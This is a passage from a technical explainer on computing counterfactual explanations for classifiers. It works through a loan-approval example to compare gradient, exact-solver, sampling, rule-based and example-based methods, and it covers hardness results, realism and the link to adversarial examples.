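| 1 | $3,100 | 1.03 | $830 | −0.52 | refuse |
| 10 | $4,810 | 1.60 | $1,280 | −0.08 | refuse |
| 100 | $5,100 | 1.70 | $1,360 | −0.0085 | refuse |

Raising λ brings the applicant closer to the boundary, but no finite λ reaches it. Near the target, the squared miss is so small that reducing it further gains almost nothing, while each step still adds to the distance. The MAD-weighted L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend has the same problem. Under it, only the years in the job change, and for any λ above about 0.4 the score settles at −1/(2λ), or −0.005 when λ is 100.

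The algorithm stops when the score is within the tolerance ε of the target. With ε = 0.01 the search ends at λ = 100, but the bank would still refuse this applicant, because x′ can be within the tolerance and on the wrong side of the boundary. In Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example, the target was a risk score of 0.5 and the printed counterfactuals reach 0.51, which would be just short of the target for anyone who started with a higher risk. An explainer therefore has to check the decision itself, and it helps to aim a little beyond the boundary. With a target of 0.1, λ = 10 gives a score of 0.014, the bank approves, and the counterfactual is only 1 percent further away than the nearest point on the boundary. With λ = 100 the score is 0.091 and the counterfactual is 7 percent further away, so it is best to stop raising λ once the decision has switched.

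Starting with a very large λ would not save much work. At λ = 100, a first step of size 0.1 would move the score from −1.3 to about 38, and the next would move it even further in the other direction. The steps would have to be more than 15 times smaller for the search to settle. Adam eases this problem by adapting its step sizes as it goes.

### Local minima and categories

The loan model is linear, so its loss has a single minimum that the search finds from any starting point, but a neural network's loss can have several. Suppose a network approves people with either a long time in the job or a very high income. A search that starts from a high income may end at an enormous raise, even though waiting two years would be a much smaller change. The random restarts are meant to avoid this. Wachter and colleagues also suggest offering the different minima as alternatives, while Mothilal and colleagues'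 method, DiCE, searches for several counterfactuals at once.

Restarts make a poor answer less likely, but they cannot show that no nearer counterfactual exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), a survey that favours exact methods, lists the known failures of gradient search. The search can change the input far more than necessary, and it may find no counterfactual even when one exists. It is also awkward to combine with strict rules about which inputs are allowed.

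Categorical features cause a different problem, because gradient descent moves in small steps and a category cannot change by a small amount. In the law-school data, race is coded as 0 or 1, but the first counterfactuals Wachter and colleagues computed gave it values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would remove the negative ones but leave the fractions. They ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This works well for one feature, but ten yes/no features would need 1,024 runs. An approach that needs less computation gives each category its own variable between 0 and 1 and penalises values that do not add up to 1. But half of one category and half of another still add up to 1, so the result has to be rounded and run through the model again.

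### Models without a useful gradient

Gradient descent needs an output that responds to small changes. If the bank's system returns a score, an outsider can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time, for example by finding that $1,000 more income raises the score by 0.06. If it returns only "approve" or "refuse", nearly all small changes leave the output unchanged.

*Tree ensembles* have this problem even when their inner workings can be inspected. A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests to a *leaf*, which holds a decision or score. An ensemble, such as a random forest, combines many trees. The output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient there is zero. This is a serious gap because ensembles are among the best models for tabular data of the kind banks hold.

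An ensemble of three trees, for example, might decide by majority vote. One tree votes to approve if income is at least $55,000, one if time in the job is at least three years, and one if debt is at most $5,000. Our applicant gets no votes. Winning one vote takes a change of 1.5 MADs in income, 1.0 in years or 1.75 in debt, but approval needs two votes. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes both income and years, at an L1 distance of 2.5.

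An early method called Feature Tweaking does not account for this. For each tree separately, it finds the small changes that would put x in a leaf with the other decision, then picks the altered input closest to x. In this example, each of its three candidates gets only one vote, so none is valid.

Lucic and Haned (2019), in *FOCUS*, made gradient descent possible by replacing the trees with a smooth approximation. A test such as "income is at least θ" normally gives 0 or 1. FOCUS replaces it with the sigmoid

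1 / (1 + e^(−σ(v − θ))),

where v is the feature's value and σ sets how steep the curve is. An input now reaches every leaf to some degree, found by multiplying the values along the path to it, and the tree's output is the weighted average over its leaves. A softmax, which turns totals into probabilities, replaces the vote.

A larger σ approximates the real tree more closely but can leave almost no gradient to guide the search. Our applicant's income is 1.5 MADs below the threshold. With σ = 1, the income test gives 0.18, and $1,000 more income raises this to 0.20, so the gradient points the right way. With σ = 10, the approximation is much closer, but the test gives 0.0000003 and hardly changes with income.

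FOCUS uses the approximation to compute the gradient and the original ensemble to check the decision. While the original decision stands, the loss includes the approximate probability of that decision. Once the decision switches, only the distance remains in the loss, so the search moves back towards x. The approximation agreed with the original model on at least 70 percent of instances in each case. That would be poor for a replacement model, but errors in the approximation cannot make an invalid counterfactual look valid, because the original ensemble checks the decision.

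Lucic and Haned tested three kinds of tree model on four datasets with several distances. FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every instance in all 42 settings, though they had chosen the values of σ and the other parameters partly to achieve this. In 36 comparisons with Feature Tweaking, FOCUS had a significantly smaller average distance in 20 and a larger one in 8. Feature Tweaking tended to do better on single trees, which makes sense because with only one tree it checks every leaf that would reverse the decision. The researchers removed all categorical features from the data, so the tests do not show how well FOCUS works on them.

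### Exact search

Gradient methods return the best input they find. Exact methods also prove that no counterfactual is nearer, or that none is nearer by more than a set margin. They can do this because many models, even complicated ones, consist of a finite number of simple pieces.

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which translates the model into a logical formula. A decision tree becomes one clause per leaf, listing the conditions on the path to it and the resulting decision. A ReLU unit, the most common building block of neural networks, becomes the formula "either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z < 0 and the output is 0", where z is the unit's input. MACE adds a formula requiring x′ to lie within a distance δ of x, and passes all the formulas to a *satisfiability solver*, a program developed for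 checking software and hardware. The solver either returns an input that satisfies them all or proves that there is none.

Binary search then narrows down the distance to the nearest counterfactual. In the loan example, suppose this L1 distance is known to be at most 4. The solver finds a counterfactual within 2, then proves there is none within 1. It finds one within 1.5, none within 1.25, one within 1.375, one within 1.3125 and none within 1.28125. After these seven rounds, the distance, which is actually 1.3, must lie between 1.28125 and 1.3125.

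Each round halves the uncertainty about the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If distances run from 0 to 1, ten rounds bring the result to within 0.001 of the smallest distance, and 17 bring it to within 0.00001. The extra rounds can matter a great deal when counterfactuals are very close to x. For a decision tree trained on credit data, the counterfactuals from MACE were on average 66 percent closer than the nearest real record with the other decision at an accuracy of 0.001, and 96 percent closer at 0.00001.

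Karimi and colleagues compared MACE with three other methods on three datasets, explaining 500 unfavourable decisions for each combination of model, dataset and distance. MACE always returned a counterfactual, and its counterfactuals were closer than those of the other methods by an average of 70 percent for census data, 75 percent for credit data and 21 percent for data on criminal defendants. They also used MACE to examine how a random forest treated age. Under L1 distance, about a fifth of the nearest counterfactuals for census records changed the person's age, and forbidding this roughly doubled the distance on average. The increase must be due to the model because MACE finds the nearest counterfactual, whereas with an ordinary heuristic it could also be due to a worse search.

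MACE is "model-agnostic" only in the sense that it handles many kinds of model. Its solver needs the complete model, so an outsider who can only submit applications cannot use it. The neural networks in the experiments had only two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Karimi and colleagues note that running time depends directly on the solver.

The main alternative is *mixed-integer programming*, which minimises a function subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the true minimum. It then splits the problem into cases and discards any case whose lower limit is higher than the value of a solution it has already found. If it runs out of time, it can still report its best solution and the gap between that solution's value and the lower limit.

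Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, used this approach in OCEAN. Their formulation, which Vidal and Ferry set out in full, treats the path of x′ through each tree as one unit of flow entering at the top. At every branching point, the flow in equals the total flow out to the left and right. A yes/no variable for each level of the tree sends all the flow at that level to one side, so it ends in a single leaf. A tree with five levels of tests can have 32 leaves but needs only five of these variables, so 100 such trees need 500, compared with up to 3,200 if each leaf had its own. Further constraints make the feature values agree with the branches taken and require the wanted decision to get a higher total score than any other. OCEAN can also exclude inputs that look like outliers, using a second set of trees built to detect them. Actionable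 recourse for linear models also uses integer programming.

For ReLU networks, each neuron gets a yes/no variable that records whether it is on or off. With every neuron's state fixed, the network is linear and the nearest counterfactual is easy to find, but there can be a huge number of combinations of states. A ReLU network with 40 hidden neurons, as many as the law-school network has, could have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. The solver rules out most of them without examining each one. Verma and colleagues point out that solver-based methods are limited to models with a linear or piecewise-linear structure.

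Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) give the newest comparison of exact methods for tree ensembles in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*. Their method, CPCF, uses *constraint programming*, in which a solver repeatedly removes values that cannot be part of any solution. If two incomes lie between the same neighbouring thresholds, every tree treats them alike, so the solver only has to choose an interval for each feature. The three-tree loan model has two intervals per feature and eight combinations in all, few enough to check by hand, but ten features with 50 thresholds each give about 10¹⁷.

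Across ten datasets and three types of ensemble, CPCF performed best overall. A method based on maximum satisfiability, which meets all the strict conditions and as many of the optional ones as possible, did particularly well when each tree cast a single vote. OCEAN was competitive when features had a moderate number of thresholds and the bank could set up the optimisation problem once and reuse it for many applicants.

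Khouna and colleagues make a good case that this effort is worthwhile. They cite comparisons in which heuristic methods proposed changes more than ten times larger than necessary. These errors may also be uneven, so that two applicants equally close to the decision boundary are given very different changes, one nearly minimal and the other far larger, and neither can tell which they received. Still, a counterfactual is optimal only for the chosen distance and constraints.

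Size is the main obstacle. When Lucic and Haned tried DACE, an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming, the free version of its solver could handle only 6 of their 12 models. The other six were ordinary ensembles of 100 to 500 trees. Parmentier and Vidal also left larger datasets and ensembles to future work.

### How hard the problem is

Better engineering may never fully remove this obstacle. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects known results on how long it takes to find a nearest counterfactual for different types of model. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of its size. An *NP-hard* problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems for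 which a proposed "yes" answer is easy to check.

| Model | Finding a nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Monotonic classifier (each feature pushes the decision in one direction only) | polynomial time |
| k-nearest neighbours, continuous features | NP-complete for L1, polynomial time for Euclidean distance |
| k-nearest neighbours, yes/no features | NP-complete |
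| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard |

Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a single tree, because one can find the nearest point in each leaf that gives the wanted decision and take the closest of these. In an ensemble, the decision depends on the combination of leaves that the input reaches. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, although many are impossible because their leaves have contradictory conditions.

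Extra requirements can make easy cases hard. For example, finding a counterfactual for a linear classifier becomes NP-complete if x′ must also pass a plausibility check carried out by a ReLU network. The complexity is unknown for most other combinations of model and requirement, including all those that involve causal relations between features.

Approximating the minimum can also be computationally hard. Artelt and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter and colleagues' loss within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. Their result covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and k-nearest neighbours, all with binary features.

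The theorem does not imply that an applicant will get advice exponentially further away than necessary, because the factor applies to the whole loss, not just to distance. A logic puzzle with many yes/no variables can be turned into a network that outputs 1 if all the puzzle's conditions hold and 0 or less otherwise. With a target of 1 and a tiny weight on distance, the minimum loss is almost zero if the puzzle has a solution and at least 1 if it has none. An algorithm with even a very loose guarantee would have to tell these cases apart, and so would solve the puzzle. The hard part is therefore finding any input that reaches the target. Artelt and colleagues also cite an older result about distance, which shows that for ReLU networks with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an L1 distance much better than ln n times the minimum, a factor of about 7 for 1,000 neurons.

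These are all worst-case results, and a network built to encode a logic puzzle is not much like a credit model. Most of the results also assume yes/no features, and little is known about continuous features such as income. Vidal and Ferry add that an NP-hard problem may still be manageable in practice, because better algorithms and hardware have together made the best mixed-integer solvers a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

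Artelt and colleagues conclude that researchers should often settle for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the closest one. Khouna and colleagues consider this risky, because a counterfactual that is not minimal overstates what a person has to do. The better choice probably depends on the model. For a linear score or a single tree, there is no reason to accept less than the closest counterfactual. For a moderate ensemble, it makes sense to try an exact solver first. With a large neural network, the bank usually has to rely on a heuristic, and should not then describe its advice as the smallest possible change. Artelt and colleagues suggest that where exact explanations are essential, this could be a reason to avoid some types of model.

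### Doing the work in advance

All the methods above start again for each applicant. *Amortised* methods do most of the computation once, by training a second model, the generator, to take any x and return a counterfactual. During training, the generator produces counterfactuals for many records, and the algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to reduce the average loss. Each request then takes a single run of the generator. Verma and colleagues trace the idea to Mahajan and others, whose generator is a kind of autoencoder, which helps keep the counterfactuals realistic.

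The linear loan model shows what a generator has to learn. A refused applicant with score s reaches the nearest point on the boundary, under Euclidean distance, by changing income, years and debt by −s/1.52 times 0.6, 1.0 and −0.4 MADs respectively. This formula works for every refused applicant, so no search is needed. Nobody can write down such a formula for a neural network, so the generator learns an approximation to it from examples.

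Training a generator saves time only if there are enough requests. If a separate search takes two seconds and training takes an hour, the generator saves time after 1,800 applicants. However, training controls only the average loss, so a generator may work well for typical applicants and fail for someone with an unusual combination of income and debt. The bank can catch invalid counterfactuals by running each one through the model, and could use a failed attempt as the starting point for a gradient search.

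Precomputation can still give exact results for tree ensembles. Vidal and Ferry describe a second 2026 method by Khouna and colleagues that builds a *counterfactual map*, a geometric index of the ensemble, and then finds optimal counterfactuals in milliseconds. Like a generator, the map is specific to one model, so the bank has to rebuild it whenever it retrains the model.

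## Finding a counterfactual from examples, rules or random search

A doctor using a diagnostic tool can enter a patient's details and read the result, but usually has no access to the model's gradient, its trees or its training data. For this situation, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed *growing spheres*, an explainer that needs only the input and a way to run the model on altered copies. Other explainers that work without access to the model's internals also use past records, which makes their results more realistic but dependent on whose records are available.

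### Random and genetic search

Growing spheres looks for the decision boundary by sampling in every direction:

1. Sample points at random in a small ball around x. If the model gives any of them a different decision, halve the radius and sample again, until none does.
2. Sample in one thin shell after another, moving outward, until some point gets a different decision. Keep the closest such point.
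3. Set the feature with the smallest change back to its original value and run the model. Continue with the next smallest until the original decision returns, then keep the last version that still had the new decision.

For the loan applicant, with changes measured in MADs, the shells cross the boundary at a distance of about 1.05. The point found there is close to the Euclidean-nearest counterfactual, which changes all three features. Step 3 first tries to drop the $1,400 debt repayment. This lowers the score by 0.14 points, and the point was only just across the boundary, so the bank refuses again and all three changes stay.

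Step 3 helps more when the model barely uses some features, because a random point changes every feature a little, even the ones that don't matter. Laugel and colleagues explained a random forest that predicted from 58 features whether a news article would be shared more than 1,400 times. For one article predicted not to exceed 1,400 shares, the final explanation changed only two features, both measures of how widely related material had been shared.

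Random sampling becomes much less efficient as features are added. If points are sampled in random directions, 10 percent farther away than the nearest point on a flat boundary, about 4.5 percent of them land across it when there are three features, and fewer than one in 10²² when there are 58. Laugel and colleagues sampled 10,000 points per shell, so with 58 features the first crossing they find is likely to be well beyond the nearest one. They accept that the points may be unrealistic, since their aim is to show what the classifier does.

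*Genetic search* builds new guesses from the best earlier ones. It scores each altered input in a population by whether the model makes the wanted decision and how close the input is to x. It then keeps the best, swaps some feature values between pairs of them (*crossover*), and changes a few values at random (*mutation*).

Suppose one candidate counterfactual for the loan application has four years in the job and $4,000 of debt, and another has an income of $62,000, with everything else unchanged. The bank would approve both, at L1 distances of 3.5 and 2.2 from the application. If the two swap debts, the first has four years in the job and the original $12,000 of debt. The bank would still approve it, and its distance falls to 1.5. A mutation from 4 to 3.7 years would reduce the distance to 1.35.

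Genetic search works as well for categories as for numbers, and it doesn't need a gradient from the model. But the population may never cross the decision boundary, and two runs can give different answers. In *NICE*, Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021) tested the genetic explainer GeCo on 40 datasets, where it found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the instances.

### Rules from a surrogate tree

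A counterfactual is a single point, but an applicant may find a range more useful, such as "more than 3.6 years in the job". Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, get such rules from a *surrogate tree*, a decision tree that imitates the model. Their explainer, LORE, relies on the decision boundary being fairly simple near any one input, even if it is complicated overall.

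1. Use genetic search to generate about 1,000 neighbours of x, aiming for half with the same decision as x and half with the other.
2. Label each neighbour with the model's decision.
3. Fit a decision tree to the labelled neighbours.
4. Read off the branch that x follows, which gives a rule for the actual decision. Among the branches that end in the other decision, keep those with the fewest conditions that x fails. These are the counterfactual rules.
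5. To get a single counterfactual, change x just enough to meet the failed conditions of one rule.

Suppose the tree for our applicant approves anyone with more than 3.4 years in the job, and approves others only if they earn more than $58,000. The applicant fails one condition on each branch, so LORE reports both rules. The first rule gives a counterfactual with 3.5 years in the job. The tree approves it, but the bank's score for it is 2.4 + 1.75 − 1.2 − 3 = −0.05, so the bank refuses it.

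The tree makes this mistake because each of its tests splits on a single feature, whereas the bank's boundary slopes. For a neighbour with the same debt and an income of $42,000, 3.4 years would be enough. The tree can therefore be right about nearly all the neighbours and still be wrong about this applicant.

The problem was common in Guidotti and colleagues' own results. Their trees reproduced the model's decisions on the generated neighbours almost perfectly, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.99, but tree and model agreed on only 59 percent of the counterfactuals built from the rules. Step 5 puts these counterfactuals right at the tree's thresholds, where even a small error in the tree changes the decision.

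Running the model on each counterfactual catches these errors. If the bank refuses at 3.5 years, the explainer can try 3.6, which works. It can instead use the closest generated neighbour that meets the rule and that the model approved in step 2, although this neighbour may differ from the applicant in other features too. The rule also needs correcting, because "more than 3.4 years" is still false for this applicant.

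A single tree for the whole dataset would avoid the need to generate neighbours for each applicant, but it is less accurate than local trees. On German credit data, a tree fitted to all the test records had an F1 score of 0.57, compared with 0.99 for the local trees. But the local trees are less repeatable because they depend on randomly generated neighbours. In ten runs on the same input, with a neural network trained on the credit data, the sets of features in the rules for the actual decision had an average overlap of 0.69, where 1 means identical sets.

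The related *foil trees* method (2018) also fits a local tree. It then reports how the branch that x follows differs from a nearby branch with the wanted decision.

### Copying from an approved applicant

The simplest way to use past records is to look up the closest one with a different decision, called the *nearest unlike neighbour*. The What-If Tool, an interactive program for inspecting models, does this. The lookup is fast and succeeds whenever at least one record has a different decision. The result is a real case, so its features can occur together.

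The neighbour usually differs from x in too many features. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, compared pairs of records with different classes in 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1 percent of the pairs differed in at most two features, and most differed in five or more. Treating values within 1 percent of each other as equal somewhat increased the number of pairs with at most two differences, but they generally remained rare.

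Brughmans and colleagues' method, NICE, copies only as much of the neighbour as it needs:

1. Find the nearest record that the model puts in the other class, counting only records that the model classifies correctly.
2. For each feature on which x and the neighbour differ, make a version of x with the neighbour's value for that feature, and run the model on it.
3. Keep the best version. If its decision has switched, stop. Otherwise repeat step 2 from this version with the remaining features.

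To get the sparsest result, the method picks the version whose score moves furthest towards the wanted decision. A second setting divides this gain by the added distance, and a third weights it by how much more the input resembles real data.

Suppose the nearest approved applicant who repaid had an income of $48,000, a debt of $10,000 and three years in the job. NICE skips any closer applicant whom the model would approve but who defaulted, because the model was wrong about them.

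| Values copied from the neighbour | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Years in job | −0.30 | refuse |
| Income | −0.82 | refuse |
| Debt | −1.10 | refuse |
| Years in job and income | 0.18 | approve |
| Years in job and debt | −0.10 | refuse |

In the first round, copying the neighbour's years in the job raises the score most, but only to −0.3. Copying the income as well in the second round raises it to 0.18, so NICE stops and leaves the debt unchanged. The advice is two more years in the job and $8,000 more income, at a MAD-weighted distance of 2/2 + 8/10 = 1.8. Copying all the neighbour's values would give a distance of 2.3, while the optimum, 2.6 more years in the job, is at a distance of 1.3.

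NICE misses the optimum because it can only copy the neighbour's values. The neighbour's three years in the job are slightly too few on their own, and the neighbour's income is more than the applicant needs. With three years in the job, an income of $45,000 would be enough, which would reduce the distance to 1.5. If the neighbour had been in the job for four years, copying that one value would have been enough, also at a distance of 1.5. The quality of the advice therefore depends a good deal on the neighbour.

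NICE always finds a counterfactual if a suitable neighbour exists, because copying every value turns x into that neighbour, whom the model is sure to approve. An older method for tables, which extends Martens and Provost's work on documents, replaces values with the average or most common value of each feature. Replacing every value this way produces a typical applicant, whom the model may well refuse.

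NICE is also cheap to run. The loan example takes five runs of the model, and 20 differing features would take at most 210.

A mixture of two real people can still be unrealistic. A 19-year-old might be given a neighbour's 15 years in the job if copying that value alone switches the decision. NICE never undoes a copy, so it may keep an early one that later copies have made unnecessary. The third step of growing spheres would undo it with little extra computation. If the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", NICE has no score to guide the order of copying, although it still reaches a valid counterfactual.

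### Reusing a change that worked for someone else

Keane and Smyth build counterfactuals from the differences between existing records. They collect pairs of records that have different classes and differ in at most two features. For a new applicant, their method finds the pair whose first member is most similar to the applicant, then gives the applicant the second member's values for the features that differ within the pair.

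Suppose the bank's files contain a refused applicant with an income of $44,000, a debt of $12,000 and one year in the job, and an approved applicant who differs only in having 3.5 years in the job. Giving our applicant 3.5 years leaves the score at −0.05, so the bank still refuses. The method then tries the years in the job of other approved applicants, chosen for being most similar to the approved one in the pair. One of them has 3.8 years, and giving our applicant that value brings the score to 0.1, so the bank approves.

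In tests on five datasets, only about 11 percent of cases had a record of a different class that differed from them in at most two features. Transferring a change from the nearest pair raised coverage to just over 40 percent, and trying further values raised it to just under 94 percent. The method fails when the records in the nearest pair differ in the wrong feature. If they differed only in debt, no suggested change would help our applicant, who would be refused even with no debt.

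Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, reduce this risk by using several nearby pairs. This almost doubled coverage on average across ten datasets, so the earlier method can't have reached 94 percent on all of them. The later tests used a different selection of datasets and a stricter check, which required the counterfactual, when there were more than two classes, to reach the same class as the record it came from, not just any new class. The 94 percent is therefore probably not typical.

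### A path through past applicants

None of these methods accounts for how the applicant would get from x to x′. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) looks for a counterfactual that a person could reach in small steps, each close to an existing profile.

1. Treat each record as a point and connect two points if they are close enough and the change between them is allowed. A rule might forbid a change of sex or a fall in age.
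2. Give each connection a cost that rises with its length and falls with the density of records around it.
3. Select as possible targets the records that the model approves with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions.
4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the target with the lowest total cost from x.

In their experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues weighted each connection by −log(p) times its length, where p is the estimated density at its midpoint. A step of length 1 has a weight of 0.69 where p = 0.5 and 4.61 where p = 0.01. FACE would therefore select six such steps through the dense region, with a total weight of 4.16, over a single step through the sparse one.

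The midpoint can mislead if a long step crosses a gap to one side of it. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), which builds on FACE, writes the cost as an integral along the whole line between two records.

FACE is sensitive to its settings. On an artificial dataset, connecting only very close records left no path to any target, while connecting distant ones allowed jumps across empty regions and gave poor counterfactuals. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a path appears.

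Large datasets are another difficulty. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran a version of FACE on a sample because that version stores a table of all pairs of records, which would have 10 billion entries for 100,000 applicants. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) instead takes a known counterfactual and builds a path towards it one record at a time.

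More fundamentally, the path may not describe anything a person could do. Each point is a different person, usually observed only once, and nobody may ever have moved from one point to the next. Two neighbouring records might belong to a nurse and an electrician with similar finances. Poyiadzi and colleagues did not compare the suggested changes with those people actually make, leaving that to future work.

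### When to use real examples

Real records are most useful when the applicant needs to know that the suggested profile is realistic, because the bank can point to someone who had it, got the loan and repaid. This matters to both the applicant and the bank. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that models are less reliable where data is sparse, so a person who adopts a profile unlike those in the data may get the loan and then default. Real records also tend to remain valid under a different model. When Brughmans and colleagues tested counterfactuals for neural networks on a random forest, 94 percent of the unaltered neighbours were still valid, compared with 68 percent of the sparsest NICE counterfactuals.

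Methods that rely on past records are less useful for someone unlike most past applicants. If the only approved record near our applicant had the same debt and time in the job but an income of $90,000, both the nearest unlike neighbour and NICE would recommend $50,000 more income, although $21,700 more is enough. Growing spheres or an optimiser could find the smaller change, because neither needs a past record with that income.

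Returning real records can also expose other people's information. The simplest version of Brughmans and colleagues' method returns a complete training record, although they say that counterfactual explanations let organisations explain decisions without disclosing private data. If the record includes enough features, such as occupation and postcode, the applicant might recognise the person. Copying only some values reveals less, but someone could still reconstruct a record by submitting many slightly different applications.

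The bank can reduce this risk by rounding the copied values and running the model again. With an income of $50,000 and three years in the job, our applicant scores 0.3 and gets the loan, without learning the neighbour's exact income.

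## Keeping the counterfactual realistic in tables, images and text

Optimisers and random search look for the nearest input with a different decision, whether or not any real person resembles it. This does limited harm with the three-feature loan model, because the bank approves everyone on one side of a plane. A more flexible model can also approve inputs in small regions where it had no training data.

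Suppose the bank replaces its score with a random forest. The forest refuses nearly everyone with our applicant's income and time in the job, but approves those who owe between $8,500 and $9,000, because the thresholds of several trees happen to overlap there. An explainer would output a $3,000 repayment as the counterfactual. It is valid and very close, but no past borrower's record supports it, and an applicant who repaid $4,000 would be refused again.

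### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such counterfactuals *unjustified*. A counterfactual is justified if a continuous path connects it to a training record that the model correctly gives the same decision, and the path never crosses the decision boundary. They test for this by sampling:

1. Find the nearest training record that the model correctly puts in the other class. Sample points evenly from the ball around x that just reaches this record.
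2. Keep the points that get the other decision, and link any two that are less than a small distance ε apart. Points joined by a chain of links form a cluster.
3. Count the cluster that contains the record as justified. For the others, sample further out in shells, adding more correctly classified records, until each cluster either connects to a record or stops growing. Clusters that stop growing are unjustified.

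| Data and model | Instances with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Average share of nearby counterfactuals that are unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston house prices, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |

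The two rows for house prices show that the choice of model matters a good deal. Logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, because its flat boundary leaves a single connected region on each side.

Laugel and colleagues then ran three explainers, including growing spheres and LORE, on the instances where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Between 63 and 100 percent of the results were justified. The lowest figure comes from the iris data, where the average risk was so low that few instances can have qualified. On the recidivism data, at least 94 percent were justified, which is much better than picking nearby counterfactuals at random. The explainers thus usually avoided the pockets, but an applicant cannot tell whether theirs did.

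A justified counterfactual can still be implausible. Under the bank's linear score, someone with an income of $1 million, a debt of $500,000 and no time in the job gets the loan. This counterfactual is justified because a path through other approved profiles connects it to real borrowers, but the bank has probably never had such an applicant.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactuals

A counterfactual that exploits a quirk of the model looks much like an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent but differ in what their features mean. People understand a change in income, but a change in the brightness of 300 scattered pixels explains nothing to them.

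Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees, using the example of a classifier that is always right. The counterfactual that changes its output from "3" to "9" is a picture of a 9 that resembles the original 3. Because the classifier never misclassifies an image, it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to x, because a more distant one may include changes that had no effect on the decision, while an attack still works if it is slightly further away than necessary.

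The definition is clear but hard to apply to loans, because the correct label for an altered applicant depends on whether that person would repay, which nobody knows when the bank gives its advice. If our applicant would default even after 2.6 more years in the job, the model has misclassified the altered input, which would count as adversarial if it is close enough to x. For two applicants with identical numbers, the same advice might be a good explanation for one and an adversarial example for the other.

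Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are often found with the same methods too. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, proved that for linear models, with suitable settings, Wachter and colleagues' method returns the same point as DeepFool. For our applicant, both return the Euclidean-nearest counterfactual from before, which changes all three features. Advice to the applicant and an attack on the bank would use the same new values, but an attacker might lie about them instead of making the changes.

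For nonlinear models, the results differ only slightly. Pawelczyk and colleagues took a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants and ranked the features by how much each method changed them. The rankings from DeepFool and from the method of Wachter and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings.

### Penalties for unrealistic inputs

The simplest remedy is to add a loss term that penalises inputs unlike the data. The contrastive explanations method (CEM) does this with an autoencoder (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Explanations based on the Missing*). It looks for *pertinent negatives*, the smallest additions to an input that would change its class. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn it into a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that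 finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual.

If δ is the change and x′ = x + δ, CEM minimises

c · (prediction loss) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x′ − AE(x′)‖₂².

The middle terms keep the change sparse and small. The last term is the squared error of AE(x′), the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x′.

Suppose incomes in the bank's records tend to rise by $5,000 with each year in the job, and our applicant is on this trend. An autoencoder that can keep only two numbers per record might keep the record's debt and its position on the trend. It would then rebuild someone with an income of $61,700 and one year in the job as someone with about $50,900 and 3.2 years.

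| Change for the applicant | Distance (L1, in MADs) | Squared rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|
| $21,700 more income | 2.17 | 2.35 |
| 2.6 more years in the job | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| $8,200 more income and 1.64 more years | 1.64 | 0 |

With a large enough γ, the search would return the last change, which is slightly larger than waiting but keeps to the usual relation between income and time in the job.

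This requires enough data to train a good autoencoder. Dhurandhar and colleagues used one for digits but not for brain scans, because they had too few scans. They also left the autoencoder out for company invoices, where they judged every allowed combination of values reasonable.

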